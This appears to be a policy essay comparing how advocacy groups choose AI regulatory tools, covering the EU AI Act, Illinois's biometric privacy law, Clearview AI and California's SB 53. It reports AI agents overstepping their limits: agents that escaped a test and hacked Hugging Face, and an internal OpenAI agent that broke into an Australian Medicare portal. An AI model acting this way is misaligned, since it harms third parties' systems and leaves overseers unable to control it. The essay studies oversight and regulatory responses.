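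The EU's AI Act contains wider bans, but they also have exceptions. It forbids employers and schools to use software that infers people's emotions, except for medical and safety reasons. It also forbids using people's biometric data to infer things such as their sexual orientation, but AlgorithmWatch, a digital rights group, notes that this ban does not apply to law enforcement. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) describes an "in-principle ban" on live face recognition by police in public places, and warns that the exceptions could make the practice seem legitimate.

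The EU's AI Act does not ban police from searching recorded footage when they suspect any crime. Danes je nov dan fears that police could use such searches to identify people at a protest. The Act also excludes AI used for national security. Statewatch's *EU’s secretive “security AI” plans need critical, democratic scrutiny, says new report* describes a further exemption, until at least 2031, for high-risk systems that EU and national authorities use.

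Governments asked for many of these exceptions. Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European artificial intelligence regulation* traces how France and other countries pushed for them, using minutes of ambassadors' meetings and interviews with attendees. A coalition statement published by EDRi also blames lobbying by police and the security industry. More expertise would not have prevented the exceptions, because the governments that negotiated the bans wanted to keep using the technology.

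### The Illinois biometric law

A private right of action lets people sue to enforce a rule when officials are unwilling or too busy to enforce it. Illinois created one in 2008 with its Biometric Information Privacy Act, which covers fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans and scans of the hand or face. A company must tell people and get their written consent before it collects this data, and must keep the data secure.

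The law lets "any person aggrieved" sue. In one case, an amusement park scanned a 14-year-old's thumbprint for a season pass without telling his parents or getting consent. According to ISBA, the state's bar association, the Illinois Supreme Court held that a person can sue over a violation of their rights under the law without showing any other injury. Privacy harms are often hard to prove or price, so the ruling makes many more lawsuits possible.

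Someone who wins can recover actual losses or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. The fixed sum is $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The court can also award lawyers' fees and order the company to change what it does.

For a time, courts counted each scan as a separate violation. Reginald Clay said the railway company Union Pacific had scanned his fingerprint about 1,500 times when he entered its facilities. Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* puts his potential claim at $7.5 million. In August 2024, the Illinois General Assembly changed the count in *Public Act 103-0769*. A company that repeatedly collects the same data from the same person by the same method now commits one violation, and a similar limit applies to repeated disclosures to the same recipient.

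| Fixed damages for collecting one person's fingerprint 1,500 times | Each scan counts | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent violation | $1.5 million | $1,000 |
| Intentional or reckless violation | $7.5 million | $5,000 |

In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the new limit on damages under BIPA to cases already pending when the law changed (Sidley, *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively*, 2026). Experts expected settlements to shrink (Law360, *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026*, 2026). Workers can still get meaningful sums. Levine's *ITS Technologies BIPA Settlement* (2026) estimates that each worker who used one company's hand or fingerprint timeclock could claim about $964.

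The amendment reduces the threat to an employer with a few hundred workers far more than to a company that scans millions of faces. Apple is being sued over how its Photos app analyses faces, and *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026) puts the possible damages at up to $32.5 billion, or $5,000 for each of 6.5 million people. In September a judge let the case continue, though without one of its three groups of claimants. *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026) reports that encrypted data in Apple's cloud could still count as under the company's control.

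### Clearview AI

Clearview AI collects photographs from public websites and lets customers search them by face. The settlement of a class action against it shows that a specific right to sue can be valuable, even though a lawsuit may change little. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so it offered the claimants the value of a 23 percent stake in the company. Illinois residents would get ten shares each. Residents of California, New York and Virginia, who had weaker claims under more general laws, would get five, and everyone else in the country would get one.

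The Clearview settlement put no new limits on the company's business. Two people connected with Public Citizen objected that it required claimants to endorse the activity they were suing over, because their payment would depend on the company's value. Hamilton (2026), in *In re Clearview AI*, rejected the argument that a fair settlement had to restrict Clearview, partly because an injunction would almost certainly have required a trial, which might have used up the company's money. But he and his colleagues cancelled the settlement in July because nobody had represented the people who would get only one share.

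The ACLU had already settled a separate lawsuit against Clearview in 2022. Under the settlement, the company cannot give private parties access to its database unless it complies with the Illinois law. Its only customers now are federal and state agencies and their contractors. The Illinois law applies only to private entities, so people cannot use it to sue state or local agencies for using such a database.

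## Do beliefs about government explain the difference between the two groups?

Civil liberties advocates reject some tools because they don't trust officials to use them fairly. Beliefs about government less obviously separate safety advocates from consumer protection advocates, since both groups want a stronger state and complain about the one they have.

### Five proposals that need a capable government

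In *AI Governance at the Frontier*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) compared five American proposals for governing AI. For each one, they asked why to govern AI, what to govern, who would do it and how. They also worked out what would have to be true for the plan to succeed. A plan that relies on incident reports, for example, needs a consistent way of reporting incidents. They called an assumption shared if at least two plans depended on it.

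| Proposal | Main harm | Who would do most of the overseeing | Licences for frontier developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's approach to frontier risk (October 2023) | Catastrophe | OpenAI, partly through a safety board shared with Microsoft | No |
| Zero Trust AI Governance (August 2023) | Harm to consumers, civil rights violations, market power | Federal agencies and Congress | No, but companies must prove that they comply |
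| Frontier AI Regulation (July 2023) | Severe risks to public safety | Government regulators | Yes, for the riskiest models |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Mass casualties or damage of $500 million | State officials | No |
| Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks, by four US senators (April 2024) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks | A new or existing federal body | Yes, in tiers based on tests |

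Four of the five plans depend on government having the talent and capacity for technical tasks such as setting standards. The exception is presumably OpenAI's, the only one that leaves most oversight to industry. If so, the consumer protection plan and three plans aimed at preventing catastrophe all need a technically capable government, so this shared assumption cannot explain why the two groups propose different tools.

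But a plan can depend on something its supporters don't believe. Anderljung and colleagues argued for licensing while conceding that government still had to build the expertise, and the Zero Trust groups thought enforcement agencies had too few resources. Narayanan and colleagues note that the proposals rarely discuss timing, so it is unclear whether their supporters thought the assumptions were already true or would become true later.

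"Technical tasks" is also a broad category. It could include both setting a standard for labelling AI-generated images and testing whether a model can help build a weapon, and an agency might manage one but not the other. Identifying assumptions takes judgement too. Narayanan and colleagues say the licensing paper does not address whether developers can prevent model theft, although that paper suggests making protection against theft a condition of a licence.

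The comparison's biggest limitation is that only one of the five plans comes from consumer protection advocates. That plan differs from the others in the harm it addresses, who wrote it and what its supporters think of government, so the comparison can't show which of these differences matters. Narayanan and colleagues warn that the five plans do not represent their sectors.

The two groups' proposals may differ because the groups tend to complain about different shortages in government. Safety advocates talk more about a lack of technical expertise, which they hope government can hire or borrow. Consumer protection advocates talk more about a lack of money and of the will to enforce, so they ask for rules that a small staff can apply. The comparison still counts against the simpler explanation that one group trusts government's abilities and the other does not.

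### The harm people fear

If the feared harm explains the choice of tool, people who fear something irreversible should want control beforehand, while people who fear harm that money can repair should be more content with fines and lawsuits. The five proposals offer some support for this. Four of them assume that identifying and tracking frontier risks before they cause harm is effective. Zero Trust, the exception, is also the only one that concentrates on consumer protection and civil rights.

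But the kind of harm people fear seems to explain which systems they want rules to cover better than whether they want government to act before or after the harm. The Zero Trust groups want companies to prove their systems safe before release, including hiring software, even though courts could often compensate the people it harms. Anthropic fears catastrophe, yet in 2024 it asked California not to let the state sue over poor precautions before any harm had occurred.

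People who share a fear of catastrophe also propose different ways to manage it. The licensing paper and SB 1047 both address severe risks from frontier models, but only the paper recommends licences, and only SB 1047 would make operators of large computing clusters keep records of their customers' use. The senators wanted both licences and reports from computing providers. OpenAI wanted its own staff to manage the danger. Narayanan and colleagues therefore warn policymakers against grouping people by the risk they fear.

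Beliefs about government explain some of these differences. Winter and Bullock trust the federal government, but not the states, with confidential reports. Kokotajlo came to prefer a pause because he expected companies to bend more complicated rules.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is the main counterexample, since it supported a government veto over AI models even though Nate Soares is pessimistic about governments. A low opinion of government probably matters more to someone who thinks that several tools might work or that a badly run regulator could do serious damage.

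Carvão and colleagues have built a tool that might help to test the role of feared harms. It scores AI policies on how strongly they emphasise safety, national security, civil rights, competition and industrial policy. None of the five scores measures how much skill government needs to carry out a policy, so a researcher would have to add a score for that before using the tool to compare the two explanations.

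### Money, jobs and training

Ties to AI companies only partly predict who prefers lighter tools. OpenAI's plan fits the pattern, but staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped write the case for licensing, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed that governments measure AI for themselves. The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposes licensing although it gets little money from companies. Companies can also be inconsistent. OpenAI's chief executive asked the Senate for a licensing agency five months before OpenAI published its plan for governing itself.

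Kokotajlo's case is useful because both his job and his views changed. By his account, he became disillusioned before he left OpenAI and left partly for that reason, so leaving did not cause the change in his views. But one person's recollection is weak evidence. A better study would follow many advocates as they changed employers and funders, and record which tools they supported before and after.

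Professional networks could shape beliefs about government even if nobody's salary depends on a policy. Tran and colleagues cite research by Furnas and others on congressional committees and think tanks aligned with the two main American parties. Of the scientific papers these groups cited, only 5 percent were cited by both sides. If safety and consumer advocates also read separate literatures, they could form different beliefs about the same government without any pressure from donors. Tran and colleagues' study of public comments on AI cannot test this, because it puts all civil society organisations in one category.

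A survey of experts could separate the explanations more directly by asking people in both groups to rate the same agency, say which harms they fear most and choose between tools. Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews focused on industry influence and don't provide that comparison. The survey would also need to ask about particular tasks, since someone might trust an agency to check paperwork but not to judge a model.

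Professional training is a poor predictor of what people propose, at least among legal scholars. Gregory Dickinson prefers to rely on judges, Cass Sunstein wants a new commission, and Gillian Hadfield proposes a market of private regulators. A person's current job may matter more. SB 1047 and the senators' framework both came from legislators, and both combine compute thresholds with checks on cloud customers and reports from computing providers. Narayanan and colleagues find this unsurprising, because people commonly think governments can adjust limits on computing power fairly easily. If so, the legislators may have chosen these tools partly because they believed officials were competent to manage them.

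### Political openings

Advocates may also ask for whatever they think they can get. If so, their proposals should change when their chances change, even if their opinion of government does not. Scott Wiener removed the specialist regulator from SB 1047 largely to improve the bill's chances, and wrote the narrower SB 53 after the veto.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener thinks it was a mistake to settle for the narrower law. His preferences apparently didn't weaken along with his bills, so the bills alone could be a misleading guide to his view of government.

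OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the attack it asked California to strengthen the law, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The attack made AI regulation more urgent and perhaps made opposition more embarrassing for the company, but it was not evidence that the state's officials had become more capable.

A new law can also give people a tool that they would not otherwise have used. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including assessments of the danger of losing control of its models. The group was acting on a fear that safety advocates hold, but it compared the company's promise with its conduct, as a consumer advocate would. An official can check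 whether a document exists without being able to judge the model it describes.

California's attorney general opened an investigation after the Hugging Face attack and later subpoenaed OpenAI for more details about the security of its models (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). The subpoena let the state demand information even though the reporting duty had not applied.

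Political opportunities explain changes over time better than they explain the original split. The licensing paper and the Zero Trust framework came out within weeks of each other in the summer of 2023, and both were aimed mainly at the US government. Their supporters knew different people in Washington but otherwise had much the same opportunities there, and they still asked for different things.

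### People who distrust the same companies

Beliefs about government explain part of why the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wants companies to prove their systems safe before release and EFF does not. EFF fears that officials will misuse their powers, but it also has doubts about catastrophe and worries that licences would help the largest companies. Distrust of industry cannot explain the disagreement, because both groups are wary of large technology companies.

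Ramzanali and Lenhart share the Zero Trust groups' distrust of industry but want a new agency. Beliefs about government may explain this difference too, since the Federal Trade Commission had become weaker by the time they wrote.

After an OpenAI agent broke into a government website, critics in Australia also agreed about the company but not about the remedy.

### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the safeguards usual in public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health body, it broke into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, using emails and text messages that a minister presented to parliament.

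| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| The breach goes unrecorded | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI knows but does not tell the government | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| The news reaches the Prime Minister's office | 10 September to about 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. It then alerted Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, by emailing an address the agency uses for security tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The agency's staff confirmed the weakness within five days of the email, so they had the technical skill to investigate once they knew where to look.

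OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records, other personal information or passwords. The agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable.

The tools that the two groups favour would have worked very differently here:

| Tool | Would it have applied? | What might have changed? | Competence needed |
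|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Only if it covered internal testing as well as release | OpenAI might have had to keep the agent away from the open internet | Inspectors with access to the company's test systems |
| Incident-reporting duty | Only if a minor breach met the threshold | Officials might have known up to 26 days earlier | Staff who could recognise the report's importance and pass it on |
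| Privacy enforcement | Probably not, without evidence that the agent reached personal data | An investigator might have checked OpenAI's account | People able to examine server records |
| Private suit | Only after disclosure, and if someone could show a loss | The company might have paid for repairs | A court able to decide whether the developer had been careless |

A licence limited to public release would not have applied, because this model was internal. A licence for development could have required OpenAI to isolate its agents from the internet, and checking for a connection takes much less expertise than predicting what an agent will do with one. But OpenAI is an American company, so Australia would have needed either American inspectors or enough leverage to impose its own conditions.

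The figure of 26 days assumes a deadline like New York's 72 hours, starting on 12 August. California's 15-day deadline would have saved only 14 days. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, because a company cannot report a breach it has not noticed. To shorten that delay, a law would have to make developers monitor their agents, and somebody would have to judge whether the monitoring was good enough. California's response to the Hugging Face attack also suggests that a reporting law written for catastrophes might not have covered the Medicare breach.

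Privacy enforcement or a private suit would be a better fit if the agent had copied patients' records. Even a law like Illinois's biometric act gives nobody a claim unless the company has violated someone's rights. Services Australia might have sued for the cost of repairs, but that would be a small bill for OpenAI.

Australia could also have used criminal law. The lawyer Blaine Hattie explained in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) that an AI agent cannot legally hold an intention. A prosecutor would have to prove that the people or company that deployed it had intention or knowledge, which would be very difficult if they had not foreseen what it would do. Toby Walsh, an AI scientist, still wanted Australia to prosecute OpenAI and hold its officers accountable. Mehreen Faruqi, a Greens senator, wanted Australia to stop building data centres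 until it had suitable AI rules. She thought companies like OpenAI would not take a government taskforce seriously.

Walsh and Faruqi agreed that the company had behaved badly and that the government should be tougher. Neither based their case for a particular tool on officials' technical skill, although Faruqi doubted that an investigation would give the government enough leverage. Their disagreement could come from their professions, their politics or what they thought would hurt the company most, and a few press comments are not enough to tell which.

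The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures worked well for malicious hacking but were not designed to recognise a new kind of incident. The main shortages were therefore of information and coordination. The review recommended that the government consider a reporting duty with deadlines and explore staff exchanges with AI companies. These exchanges would carry the same risk of capture as government posts partly funded by companies.

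In November the government announced plans for a dedicated regulator, with penalties for companies that do not report cyber incidents quickly or that refuse independent checks of their models. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), officials also accepted a recommendation to consider a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. A prosecutor would have to show that the developer had not taken reasonable steps. This avoids some of the difficulty of proving intent, but a court would have to decide which steps are reasonable.

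The breach exposed gaps in the government's ability to respond but also made ministers more willing to regulate, which fits the explanation based on political openings. Doubts about competence still shaped the debate over how the new system should work. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked the government to set capability requirements for the people who test high-risk models and investigate incidents, and its chief executive asked where those people were in the plan.
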